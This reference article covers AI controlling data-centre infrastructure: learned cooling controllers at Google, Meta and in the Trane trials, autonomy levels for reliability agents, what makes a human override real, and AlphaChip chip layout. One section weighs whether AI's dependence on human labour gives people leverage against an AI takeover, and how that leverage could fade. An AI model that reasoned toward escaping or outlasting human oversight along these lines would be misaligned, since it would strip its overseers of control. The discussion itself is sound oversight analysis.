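# AI systems that run and design their own computing infrastructure

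## What it means for AI to run the machines it depends on

A large AI model is a set of numbers stored in the memory of specialised chips. It produces answers only while those chips have electricity, cooling, network links and software to coordinate them. For most of computing's history, people and conventional software managed all of this. AI now does some of the work. Machine-learned controllers set the cooling in Google data centres, AI tools help engineers lay out new chips, and language models investigate failures in live online services. Each case raises the questions of which decisions have passed from staff to AI and whether staff could still take them back.

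### What a large model needs to keep working

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), or accelerators with the same purpose, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). They are made on silicon wafers in factories called fabs. AI companies need a steady supply because a GPU lasts only about five to seven years, as estimated by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Only a handful of firms carry out each step of production, and much of the knowledge is held by engineers who learned it on the job. Supply is also tight. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency, describes a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which the agency expects to last through at least the end of 2027.

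The infrastructure also includes the building, with its power and cooling systems. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, servers use about 60% of a modern data centre's electricity, storage around 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling uses from about 7% at an efficient giant site to more than 30% at a less efficient company-owned one. Batteries and backup generators supply electricity during power cuts. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while the largest AI centres can draw more than 100, which the IEA equates to the yearly consumption of 100,000 households. An AI data centre's load can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second, too fast for a person to respond by hand.

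Cluster software decides which machine runs which program. Google's is called Borg, so no particular machine at Google runs the mail service. Training a large model puts unusual strain on this software because thousands of chips work in lockstep and one failed GPU can halt the whole job, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) explains. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. The same paper cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes.

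Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep large online services running and are on call to respond to incidents, which are failures or degradations of a live service. Software now handles many faults before these engineers hear of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records failures from a training run in which automatic recovery failed in two cases, 2% of the total, and people restored service. Staff also sometimes had to stop a serving program that kept crashing. Other faults are much harder to trace. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs with 37 interruptions from numerical problems, including chips that silently computed wrong results. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, after investigations that took several hours to several days.

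### Rules, learned controllers and agents

Three quite different kinds of software do this work, and it is easy to run them together under the name of AI.

In rule-based automation, an engineer writes rules in advance, such as one that opens a valve further if the data hall passes a certain temperature. Anyone who can read the rule can predict the action, but the rule fails when something happens that the engineer did not foresee.

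Engineers give a machine-learned controller past measurements, a quantity to minimise and limits to respect. A neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from data, predicts the result of each possible action, and the software picks the action with the best predicted result. The choice may surprise the people who built the controller, but it comes from a fixed set of options, such as valve positions and setpoints (the target values for a piece of equipment).

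An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The actions it can take depend on which tools its owners connect. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The problem would normally have taken two to three days to solve.

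When a system uses both rules and agents, working out which did what takes some care. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training cluster of about 2,000 accelerators on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Rules catch the faults that engineers already know about. When an unfamiliar fault slows a job, a language-model agent compares measurements across machines until it finds the faulty one. Another agent then drafts a rule for that fault, tests it against past data and adds it to the existing rules, so the next occurrence needs no investigation.

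The average time to restart an interrupted job on this cluster fell from 2.52 hours in March 2025, when operators did it by hand, to under ten minutes in July. Over the same months, the share of hardware failures that the system resolved without people rose from 43% to 98%, although the 43% is hard to reconcile with wholly manual recovery in March. Most of the drop in restart time, from 2.52 hours to 0.37, came in April, when the team began to deploy rule-based recovery, so the figures don't support crediting the language model with the whole improvement.

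So the fair baseline for AI is the automation that already exists. At Google, software was doing much of the work before machine learning was applied to it. O'Reilly's *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter from a handbook by the company's reliability engineers, argues that automation is better than manual operation in most circumstances, and that a system that needs neither is better still. Once someone has turned a task into software, anyone can run it, and the chapter says that "decoupling operator from operation is very powerful." A learned cooling controller mostly replaces another controller, and may take over a decision that no person had made by hand for years.

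### Who decides and who acts

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to staff. It worked in advisory mode, in which the AI recommends an action and a person decides and carries it out. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* reports that by 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly. This is closed-loop control, in which a system measures, decides and acts repeatedly without a person approving each action. Every five minutes, according to engineers quoted by CFOtech, the software reads thousands of sensors and predicts how combinations of actions would affect energy use. It then sends its choice to a local control system, which checks the instructions before carrying them out. Google moved to direct control because following the recommendations took "too much operator effort and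 supervision", according to the engineers in MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube*.

A closed loop does not require AI. A household thermostat is one, with a single rule.

Some systems fall between giving advice and running a closed loop. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, defines five levels of autonomy, L0 to L4, for Google's agents that handle production failures. In the table below, "Acts" means that the agent carries out a change on the real system, which is called actuation.

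| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves | Acts | Handles problems that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | People | People | People | People |
| L1, assisted | Software | AI | People | People | People |
| L2, partial | Software | AI | People | AI | People |
| L3, high | Software | AI | AI | AI | People |
| L4, full | Software | AI | AI | AI | AI |

The paper is not quite consistent about the bottom of the scale. Its text calls everything at L0 human-driven, while its table marks monitoring as automated even there. The table is probably closer to practice, since the text has people at L0 investigating alerts, and something has to raise an alert. (The table also heads the approval column "Mitigate"; a mitigation is an action that stops the harm of an incident, whether or not its cause has been repaired.)

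Suppose a pump fails and the temperature in a server hall starts to climb. At L0, an alarm sounds, and an engineer works out what is wrong, decides to start the standby pump and starts it. At L1, called advisory mode, the AI compares the sensor readings and suggests starting the standby pump, but the engineer still makes the decision and issues the command. At L2, the AI prepares the command, the engineer approves it and the software starts the pump.

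At L3, the AI starts the standby pump before the engineer reads about the failure, because this is on a short list of actions it may take alone. If the standby pump also fails, the AI hands the problem to a person. At L4, the AI handles the second failure itself. It detects that the hall is still heating, moves computing work to another building, monitors the temperature, reverses any step that made matters worse, and closes the incident once the hall is stable.

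Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the move from L2 to L3 the critical step because, from L3 on, changes no longer need a person's approval in real time. That seems right, though approval at L2 can become a formality. They warn that code reviewers facing too much machine output tire and begin to rubber-stamp it, and an engineer with a queue of proposed fixes at three in the morning faces much the same risk.

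The scale shows who does each task today, but not whether anyone could take a task back from the AI. It might be easier to take back control from an L4 system with a good backup and practised staff than from an L2 system whose approvers no longer understand the plant.

### What counts as a real override

An override is when a person stops or replaces an automated system's action and the plant or service keeps working afterwards. Keeping it working is the harder requirement, because anyone can stop a data centre by cutting its power. This reference uses its own test with four conditions, and a system that fails any of them has no real override.

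There must be a stop switch that the AI cannot block. If the stop command passes through software that the AI controls, or the AI has permission to change the switch, the switch works only as long as the AI doesn't interfere. In the server hall, this could be a separate control circuit for the pumps.

An engineer can override the AI system only if someone notices the problem before it does damage. When a data hall loses its cooling, there is little time to discuss a response because, according to the IEA, an AI server rack gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers.

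Staff must be able to run the system without the AI, either by hand or with a fallback controller, a simpler set of rules that takes over when AI control fails or is switched off. If they rely on the fallback, they must still understand its rules well enough to tell when the rules are wrong. Companies may not want to pay to maintain this ability. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that do not scale.

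Finally, switching the AI off must cause a small enough loss that people would accept it. By the *SIGMA* figures, an interruption to a job on 2,048 accelerators wasted about 5,200 accelerator-hours at March's manual recovery speed and about 330 at July's speed. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that failed every half hour, restarts of two and a half hours would leave the job idle five-sixths of the time. These numbers come from different clusters, so this is only an illustration, but at that scale returning to manual recovery would amount to abandoning the training run.

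### Whether AI's need for people gives them leverage

Some writers find AI's dependence on human labour reassuring. An essay by AI Impacts responds to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, in which a powerful system kills everyone at once. The essay argues that such a system would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants, make the spare parts and build the GPUs. The system might learn to do all this alone, but it would have to practise first to be sure, and people would spot an AI manufacturing semiconductors much more easily than one lying about its aims. The essay acknowledges that its argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, for which survival matters.

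The journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots could fix an overhead power line or replace a failing server. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, written with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, Lee saw less than a 10% chance that AI could sustain itself with no people at all within 20 years. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years, partly because companies can profit by training AI on the unwritten knowledge those workers hold. The labour market supports Lee's view for now. Fortune (2026) reported in August that AI has left the American energy sector needing 500,000 more workers by 2030. But it also described fleets of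 robots as only "a few years away", so the need for those workers may not last through Cotra's ten years.

The reply to the leverage argument accepts that dependence gives people influence, but holds that this influence will fade. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without their labour. If AI replaces that labour, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike, for example, has less force when the employer can use AI instead. They expect competition to drive the change, since firms that keep strict human oversight would fall behind those that do not. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems about to take over. They are writing about whole societies, but the last point applies directly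 to a server hall, which would lose the staff who could run the cooling without the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues think people would not necessarily notice and stop this loss of leverage, because companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to shape the politics that might restrain them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is fair, because people's leverage shrinks only if they keep handing over the work, which they could decline to do.

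In a January 2026 essay, Cotra instead expects AI companies, fabs and their equipment makers to race to automate once AI can do every job in its own production. She thinks regulation and physical bottlenecks will delay them by a couple of years at most. She also considers it plausible that AI could take over while it still needs people for physical tasks. Lee partly agrees. He considers it theoretically possible that an AI could make a society's decisions while people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it. An AI in that position would have good reason to keep its technicians alive but no reason to let them make decisions.

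How much leverage remains may therefore depend on how many people it takes to keep the machines running. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions to sustain today's AI systems, and she would like someone to map the whole production chain and track the number as it falls. An AI or its owners would find it very hard to coerce or win over tens of millions of workers in many countries, but if a few hundred could do the work, they would need only a small number of people who were frightened or willing.

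## Cooling control in data centres

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which a cooling plant has to remove from the building day and night. Google and other companies have handed this job to learned controllers, and several published accounts are detailed enough to show which decisions the software took over and which staff kept.

### How a cooling plant works

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues) describes the cooling loop in a typical data centre. Air-handling units blow cold air into the aisles in front of the server racks. The air picks up heat from the servers and returns to the units, where pipes of cold water absorb the heat. Pumps send the warmed water to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, which moves the heat into a second water loop called the condenser loop. This loop runs to cooling towers outside, where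 some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. In cold weather, some plants can cool the water without running the chiller's compressors, which engineers call free cooling.

Each machine has its own setpoints. A chiller, for instance, has a target temperature for the water it sends out, and a simple controller keeps the water at that temperature. The usual type is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which adjusts a fan or valve according to how far a reading is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Above these controllers sits a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations, which determines which machines run and at what setpoints. Engineers write it from experience and basic physics. With these controls, even an ordinary plant runs in a closed loop.

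Choosing good setpoints is hard because the machines affect one another. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the towers and the chillers. If the tower fans run faster, the condenser water comes back colder, and the chiller needs less power to push heat into it. The best balance between the two changes with the weather, the humidity, the amount of heat and the number of machines running. Adding a second chiller can also raise or lower energy use, depending on the load. At one plant in mild weather, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of heat), but less than one at 800 tons.

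A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed together move about as much air as one at full speed, using a quarter of the power.

A plant with a dozen such settings has too many combinations for anyone to test them all. Luo and colleagues count about ten million, even when they allow only four values for each continuous setting. Google adds that engineers can't write a rule for every kind of weather and operating condition, and that a model tuned for one building may not work in another. The local controllers can also work against each other. In the data centre that Lazic and colleagues studied, some air-handling units could end up nearly idle while others ran at full capacity to compensate. Engineers deal with these problems by leaving a safety margin, and much of what a learned controller saves comes from reducing that margin. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025)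 report in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most data centres still use hand-tuned controllers that run conservatively to prevent overheating.

### From recommendations to direct control

Google's engineers trained the 2016 recommendation system on data that thousands of sensors had already collected, such as temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. The system used an ensemble, which is a group of neural networks that learn the same task separately, to predict the site's future power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.10 means that cooling, electrical losses and other overhead add 10% to the energy used for computing. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended actions would not push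 the plant outside its limits.

Google tested the system on a live data centre by turning its recommendations on and off, and reported that they cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The overhead part of the PUE fell by 15%, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead at that site. In its announcement, Google described the 40% both as a maximum and as a consistent result, and illustrated the test with one typical day, so the figure probably shows what one site achieved under favourable conditions.

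Operators learned from these recommendations. They learned, for example, to spread the cooling load across more equipment instead of less, which is less surprising given how steeply a fan's power use rises with its speed. DeepMind reports that the operators themselves also asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. Keeping a person in the loop would in any case have been hard with the later system, which produced instructions every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

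### The 2018 loop and its safeguards

In each run of the five-minute loop, the cloud software starts with a fresh snapshot of the plant and billions of possible actions. It predicts energy use and temperature, discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain or would break a safety limit, and picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. On a cold January night, it might make the water colder than normal, because chilling water takes little energy in winter air and the rest of the plant then needs less energy. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data centre operator, was amazed to see the system learn to do this.

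At the data centre, the local control system compares the chosen settings with its own limits and, if they pass, changes the equipment.

DeepMind lists eight safety mechanisms. It describes most of them in a phrase, so the right-hand column below is partly inference.

| Mechanism | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation: the software rejects actions when it has low confidence in them | Settings that look good only because the networks have seen little data like them |
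| Two-layer verification: the cloud software checks an action against the operators' limits, and the local system checks it again | A mistake in the cloud software, or an instruction unsuitable for that site |
| Continuous monitoring of the safety limits | A plant that drifts out of bounds after an action has passed both checks |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | The delay before a person notices a violation and responds |
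| Smooth transfer during failover | Sudden changes that could strain equipment or disturb temperatures |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | A broken link that leaves the plant following old instructions |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | A plant with no controller once the AI is off |
| Human override that supersedes any AI action | A bad action that every automatic check allows |

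The operators no longer chose or applied the settings, but they still wrote the list of limits. They could also leave AI mode at any time, and the older on-site rules would then take over as the fallback controller. Because the AI's instructions had to pass through a separate system at the site, this arrangement seems to meet the requirement for a switch that the AI cannot block, although DeepMind does not describe the wiring.

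Both verification layers compare an action with limits that people have written down, so the second layer adds little protection if nobody thought to write the relevant limit. A drifting sensor could also mislead both. DeepMind partly allowed for such problems by restricting the system to a narrower operating range than the plant could physically handle, accepting smaller savings in return.

### How far the 2018 savings can be trusted

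Over nine months, the improvement from direct AI control grew from 12% at launch to around 30%. DeepMind measured it in kilowatts per ton, the power the plant needs for each unit of cooling, and compared it with the site's performance before AI control. This is weaker evidence than switching the system on and off, because the weather, equipment and load may also have changed.

DeepMind attributes the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the period. Fuenffinger likewise said, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." More data probably explains part of the improvement, but the graph behind the claim shows a trailing twelve-month average for a system that had been running for only months. If the average included time before launch, some of the rise would come from AI-controlled months replacing earlier ones in the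 average.

The earlier 40% figure, for recommendations, is a best case from one site. The later 30% figure, for direct control, is an average and uses a different measure and baseline, so the gap between them doesn't show that direct control did worse.

### The Trane trials

The best public evidence on this kind of controller comes from outside data centres. Luo and colleagues, most at DeepMind or Google, worked with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems, to run the chiller plants of two real facilities. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

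The software, named BCOOLER, used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions which ones bring the most reward, in this case for low energy use. Every five minutes it received 50 measurements from the plant and chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers to run. Ten neural networks predicted how much energy each possible choice would use over the next 15 minutes and how it would affect 24 quantities that had to stay within limits.

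The software generated up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step and filtered them with a deliberately pessimistic rule. It kept an action only if

predicted value + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit.

Suppose the supply water must not go above 45°F. If the networks predict 44.5°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.3°F, the sum is 44.8°F and the software keeps the action. With a standard deviation of 0.7°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the software rejects it, even though the average prediction is within the limit. Disagreement between the networks is a sign that their predictions are unreliable.

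Among the remaining actions, the software usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding the spread as a penalty. But 5% of the time it treated the spread as a bonus, which favoured promising actions with uncertain results. This meant about 14 small experiments a day on a working building, all within the predicted limits. The experiments were necessary because a controller that only repeats familiar actions collects no data on any others. The networks trained again every day on the new results.

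To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's effects on the plant would not carry over into the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and heat loads. This is a much fairer test than a comparison with past years.

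BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the existing control rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Those rules were better than usual because engineers had tuned them while preparing the buildings for AI, so the savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. BCOOLER did best in cool weather and at low load. The gains shrank when the plant was close to full capacity, because there were fewer choices to make. Both trials took place between the extremes of summer and winter, so BCOOLER's performance over a full year is untested.

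The savings also grew during the trial that the team charted over time. Luo and colleagues give more data, software fixes and easier autumn weather as possible reasons, but cannot separate their effects. The cause of the rise in Google's savings from 12% to 30% is uncertain in the same way.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as the evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that two field experiments are not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres without a public primary source showing that they use reinforcement learning rather than ordinary predictive control. This seems a little strict, since Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one that cools Google's data centres, and several of them worked at the company that built it.

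### What made the trials difficult

Luo and colleagues list six difficulties, and the most instructive is the shortage of useful data. They had no accurate simulator of the plants, and their records, which covered most of a year, came from fixed rules that kept many settings constant. A network could predict energy use in those records quite well from the weather and the load alone, and it learned to ignore the settings completely. This made it useless for choosing settings, even though it would score well in a standard test.

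The team found this by changing one setting at a time, such as moving a chiller's target temperature by half a degree, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They then cut the number of inputs to force the networks to use the settings. Finally, they discarded the data recorded under the old rules, though there was about ten times as much of it, and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own control. A single plant yields about 300 examples a day, and the building managers expected the AI to perform as well as the old rules within a few weeks.

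Defining the safety limits was a second difficulty, and it directly affects what people can hand over to the software. The managers could tell at once whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to write down all their criteria. After long discussions, the team had 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. The software could guarantee that it met the constraints on actions, but it had to rely on its predictions to meet those on measurements. It kept to most of the measurement limits about as often as the old rules did.

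Some of the constraints contradicted one another, and at times the software filtered out every candidate action. At other times the old rule-based controller took actions that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited, which showed that those limits were too tight, and the team relaxed them with Trane. This took months of work between people who understood the plant and people who understood the software. A list of limits not tested against a working controller would probably contain similar mistakes, and errors that make the list too loose are harder to find than those that make it too tight.

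The plants also changed during the trials. Minerals, dirt and biofilm build up on heat exchangers, and efficiency jumps when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors also drift. In one case the supply water had a limit of 45°F, but a chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the sensor on the main pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave exactly 45°F in the main pipe. The setting was correct, but an operator who saw only the 47°F might well have switched BCOOLER off.

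The software also had to decide within a minute of getting new data, so the team capped the number of candidates. Free cooling and ordinary chiller operation use different settings, so BCOOLER produced settings for both and the plant used only those that applied. Actions also differed in how long they took to play out. A change in water flow takes effect in about five minutes, but the chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, and balancing wear among them takes weeks. The team therefore wrote rules by hand for how many chillers should run, which was among the most consequential decisions in the plant, and left the order of the chillers out of the AI's control.

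The old rules ran each plant by default, and the plant accepted BCOOLER's recommendations only after an operator had flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerance or failed to produce an action. DeepMind's team or the building management provider could also turn BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with its choices, and Trane then had to flip the switch by hand before it could resume. Because the two controllers ran the plant on alternating days, everyone could also see that the fallback still worked, though few permanent installations would have a reason to alternate.

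### Learning with a few hours of data, or with a simulator

Other teams have dealt with the shortage of data in different ways. In 2018 Lazic and colleagues at Google controlled the fans and water valves of the several dozen air-handling units on a server floor. They used model-predictive control, which predicts the results of a sequence of actions, carries out only the first and then plans again. Their controller repeated this every 30 seconds, using a simple linear model instead of a neural network.

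The model learned from three hours of random but limited changes to the fans and valves. It outperformed a model trained on a week of ordinary records, 56 times as much data, for much the same reason that Trane's records were of little use. The authors estimated a potential saving of about 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor, compared with the existing PID controllers. This figure is tentative because they compared only about a day of operation with a week of the old system, and because the old controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded.

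Meta trained its cooling control software in simulation because a miscalculation during experiments on a live data centre could cause problems such as a loss of power (Meta, 2022). The simulator uses the physics of the building, including its shape, materials and cooling equipment, to predict temperatures and energy use. The software starts from real past conditions and tries out actions in the simulator, which can also produce weather and loads that the building has never experienced.

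Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a reinforcement learning controller has directly set the supply airflow in one pilot region since 2021. Most of Meta's existing sites cool their servers with outside air, so the airflow determines how hard the fans work and how much water the plant has to evaporate. The energy used by the supply fans, which are only part of the cooling system, fell by 20% on average and water use fell by 4%, while temperatures stayed within specification. Meta kept the temperature and humidity limits fixed, so the AI controlled an important but quite narrow decision.

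Zhan and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, trained a controller directly on past records. They built some of the physics of heat flow into its neural network so that it could handle conditions missing from the data. During 2,000 hours of tests in a commercial data centre, the controller set fan speeds and water valves in a closed loop and cut cooling energy by 14% to 21% without breaking a safety limit.

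### Who uses it in 2026

Few published studies involve real installations. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, September 2026), a review, classified 28 studies of control methods. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation, and five reached physical hardware or a production site. The review worked from abstracts, so the exact counts may be a little off. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the savings companies report are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve. Google's 40% saving from 2016 is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

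Google and Meta are the clearest examples of large operators that have given AI direct control over cooling. In 2018 DeepMind said the system was running in "multiple" Google data centres, and no later count seems to be public. Meta wrote in 2024 that it was extending its controller to existing data centres over the next couple of years, but didn't say how many. The share of either company's data centres where AI now controls cooling is therefore unknown.

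Many newer AI data centres cool their chips with liquid, which presents a different control problem. A coolant distribution unit pumps the liquid to the racks, and the liquid's temperature can jump when thousands of GPUs start working at once. Phaidra, a Seattle start-up, sells software for these units. Its chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote DeepMind's 2018 account and led the work at Google. In March 2026 Phaidra announced a collaboration on liquid cooling with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. GeekWire reported that CoreWeave and the data centre operator Applied Digital had been working with Phaidra to test and deploy the method.

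Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* page reports that in production tests the software cut temperature spikes of 5–6°C to about 1°C. Phaidra sells the software, and the result measures temperature stability, not energy use. CoreWeave, a customer, offers some confirmation that the software is in use. Its *Liquid Cooling for AI Data Centers* lists AI agents for managing heat among the features of its sites, but doesn't say how many sites have them.

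Phaidra also sells Prism, read-only software that looks for early signs of trouble in data from the cooling and power systems, helps staff find the cause and answers questions in ordinary language. Prism cannot change a setpoint, and it resembles L1 on the scale from L0 to L4. In October 2026, *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reported that Aligned Data Centers would use Prism across all its sites. Aligned's chief technology officer, Michael Welch, described such systems as supporting the expertise of its teams.

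The same supplier offers both arrangements, so some customers evidently prefer advice even when direct control is available. Operators expressed a similar preference in a survey described in 01net's *Uptime Institute 16th Annual 2026 Global Data Center Survey* (2026). Read-only access also avoids most of the work on constraints that took up so much of the Trane trials. Other companies are only starting to test AI cooling control. NTT Data, a large data centre operator, and the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin planned to begin a trial in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

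Besides the number of sites, the companies' accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the override. Google and Meta do not report how often operators have switched the AI off, how often it has handed back control by itself, or how the plant behaved afterwards. Google's published savings figures also stop in 2018. An override that staff have used fifty times without trouble is better tested than one nobody has touched for years, but the public accounts do not show which of these descriptions is closer to the truth.

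### The price of switching the AI off

Energy savings are also a measure of how much an operator depends on the AI, because the operator loses them by returning to the old control rules. If a site uses 100 megawatts (MW) for computing and 10 MW for overhead, including 6 MW for cooling, an AI that cuts cooling energy by 30% saves 1.8 MW, or about 1.6% of the site's 110 MW. Switching the AI off would then use an extra 43 megawatt-hours a day, which would cost roughly $3,000 at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour.

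That is a small bill for a site of this size. Operators with serious doubts about the controller could leave it off for a month while they investigated, and the extra electricity would cost less than $100,000. With the 9% saving from the weaker Trane trial, the extra electricity would be only about 0.5% of site power. It would be far higher in an inefficient building where cooling takes 30% of the electricity, since a 30% saving there would equal 9% of site power.

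The newest hardware may further reduce the energy an AI controller can save. Parker (2026) writes in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* that Nvidia's latest servers accept coolant at up to 45°C. At that temperature, a plant can reject much of its heat through dry coolers, which are essentially large outdoor radiators, so it needs chillers less.

But returning to the old rules can become harder if the company puts the saved power to use. Suppose the site has a grid connection of exactly 110 MW, and its owner uses the spare 1.8 MW to run more servers. Returning to the old rules would then push the site over its limit unless staff first shut some of those servers down. Phaidra advertises its software as a way to free power for computing that earns revenue.

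Phaidra also says operators can run their cooling water warmer without risk to the GPUs, because its software keeps temperature spikes small. A site that did this would lose the safety margin its fallback controller relied on. If that controller still allowed spikes of 5–6°C, staff could not safely switch back to it at the new water temperature. They would have to cool the water before switching off the AI, which would be difficult if they were switching it off because it had stopped controlling the temperature.

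## AlphaChip and the layout of Google's AI chips

AlphaChip is a program that arranges the large components of Google's AI chips. In 2021, Google's researchers described it as far faster than human designers and at least as good, and chip designers have argued about that claim ever since. The argument also matters for human control, because engineers would lose more by giving up AlphaChip if it is much better than other methods.

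### Why floorplanning is hard

A chip begins as a written description of what its circuits should do. Software turns this into a netlist, which lists every component and the connections between them. Floorplanning means deciding where the large components go on the silicon.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the Nature paper that introduced the method, describes a chip as consisting of dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a computing unit. Each TPU block the team tested held up to a few hundred macros (large pre-designed components such as memory arrays), as well as millions of standard cells (the tiny logic gates that fill the space between the macros).

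If two connected macros sit far apart, signals between them arrive later and use more power. If too many components crowd into one area, the wires don't fit. Moving a macro closer to one neighbour usually moves it away from another, so engineers can't settle the positions one by one. The number of possible layouts is also enormous. Mirhoseini and colleagues calculate that 1,000 groups of components can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 cells in more than 10^2,500 ways, compared with about 10^360 for the board game Go.

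Engineers lay out chips with electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software for designing and checking chips. In the process described in the Nature paper, a designer arranges the macros, waits up to 72 hours for the tools to evaluate the layout, and repeats these steps for months.

Programs that place macros automatically are much older than AlphaChip, and three kinds matter for the dispute. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, starts with any layout and makes many small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps most changes that help and, especially early on, some that hurt, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout. Analytical placers move all the components at once. One, RePlAce, treats the components as electric charges that push each other apart. The third kind is the automatic placers sold by EDA companies, whose workings are secret.

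### How AlphaChip places the macros

Google's researchers treat floorplanning as a game in which each move places one macro. To simplify the game, they first use a standard program to group the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, and they divide the block's area into a grid that averages about 30 rows by 30 columns.

The software represents the netlist as a graph whose nodes are macros and clusters and whose edges are the connections between them. A neural network then builds a numerical description of each node, starting with facts such as the node's type, width and height. For each edge, the network combines the descriptions of the two nodes it joins, then updates each node by averaging the results from all its edges. After several rounds, a macro's description also reflects the components around it. The researchers first trained this network to predict the quality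 of 10,000 finished layouts, so that it would learn which features of a netlist matter.

A second part of the network uses these descriptions to place the macros, starting with the largest. For each macro, it gives every grid cell a probability. The software rules out any cell where the macro would overlap another or push the area's density above a limit of 0.6, then picks one of the remaining cells at random according to the probabilities. Once all the macros are placed, a simpler method positions the clusters of standard cells. Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares this method to a system of springs that pull connected components together.

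The network receives a reward only at that point. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely, and the game starts again. Mirhoseini and colleagues trained the network on 20 TPU blocks before giving it a new one. This pre-training took 48 hours and is the main difference from the older methods, which carry over nothing from one block to the next. A pre-trained network can lay out a new block in under a second, but for their main results the researchers trained it further on each new block for up to six hours.

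### The reward and a small example

Ideally the reward would come from the EDA tools, which measure the speed and power use of a complete layout. But the network needs tens of thousands of examples. At 72 hours each, even 10,000 evaluations would take 82 years if run one after another. The researchers therefore used a quick approximation:

reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

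All three terms lower a layout's reward, so better layouts have rewards closer to zero. Congestion measures how much of the available wiring space the connections would use, averaged over the most crowded tenth of the grid. Density measures how tightly the components are packed.

Until the wires have routes, the software can only estimate their length. For each connection, it draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins (the points where the wire attaches) and adds the rectangle's width to its height. Engineers call this sum the half-perimeter wire length.

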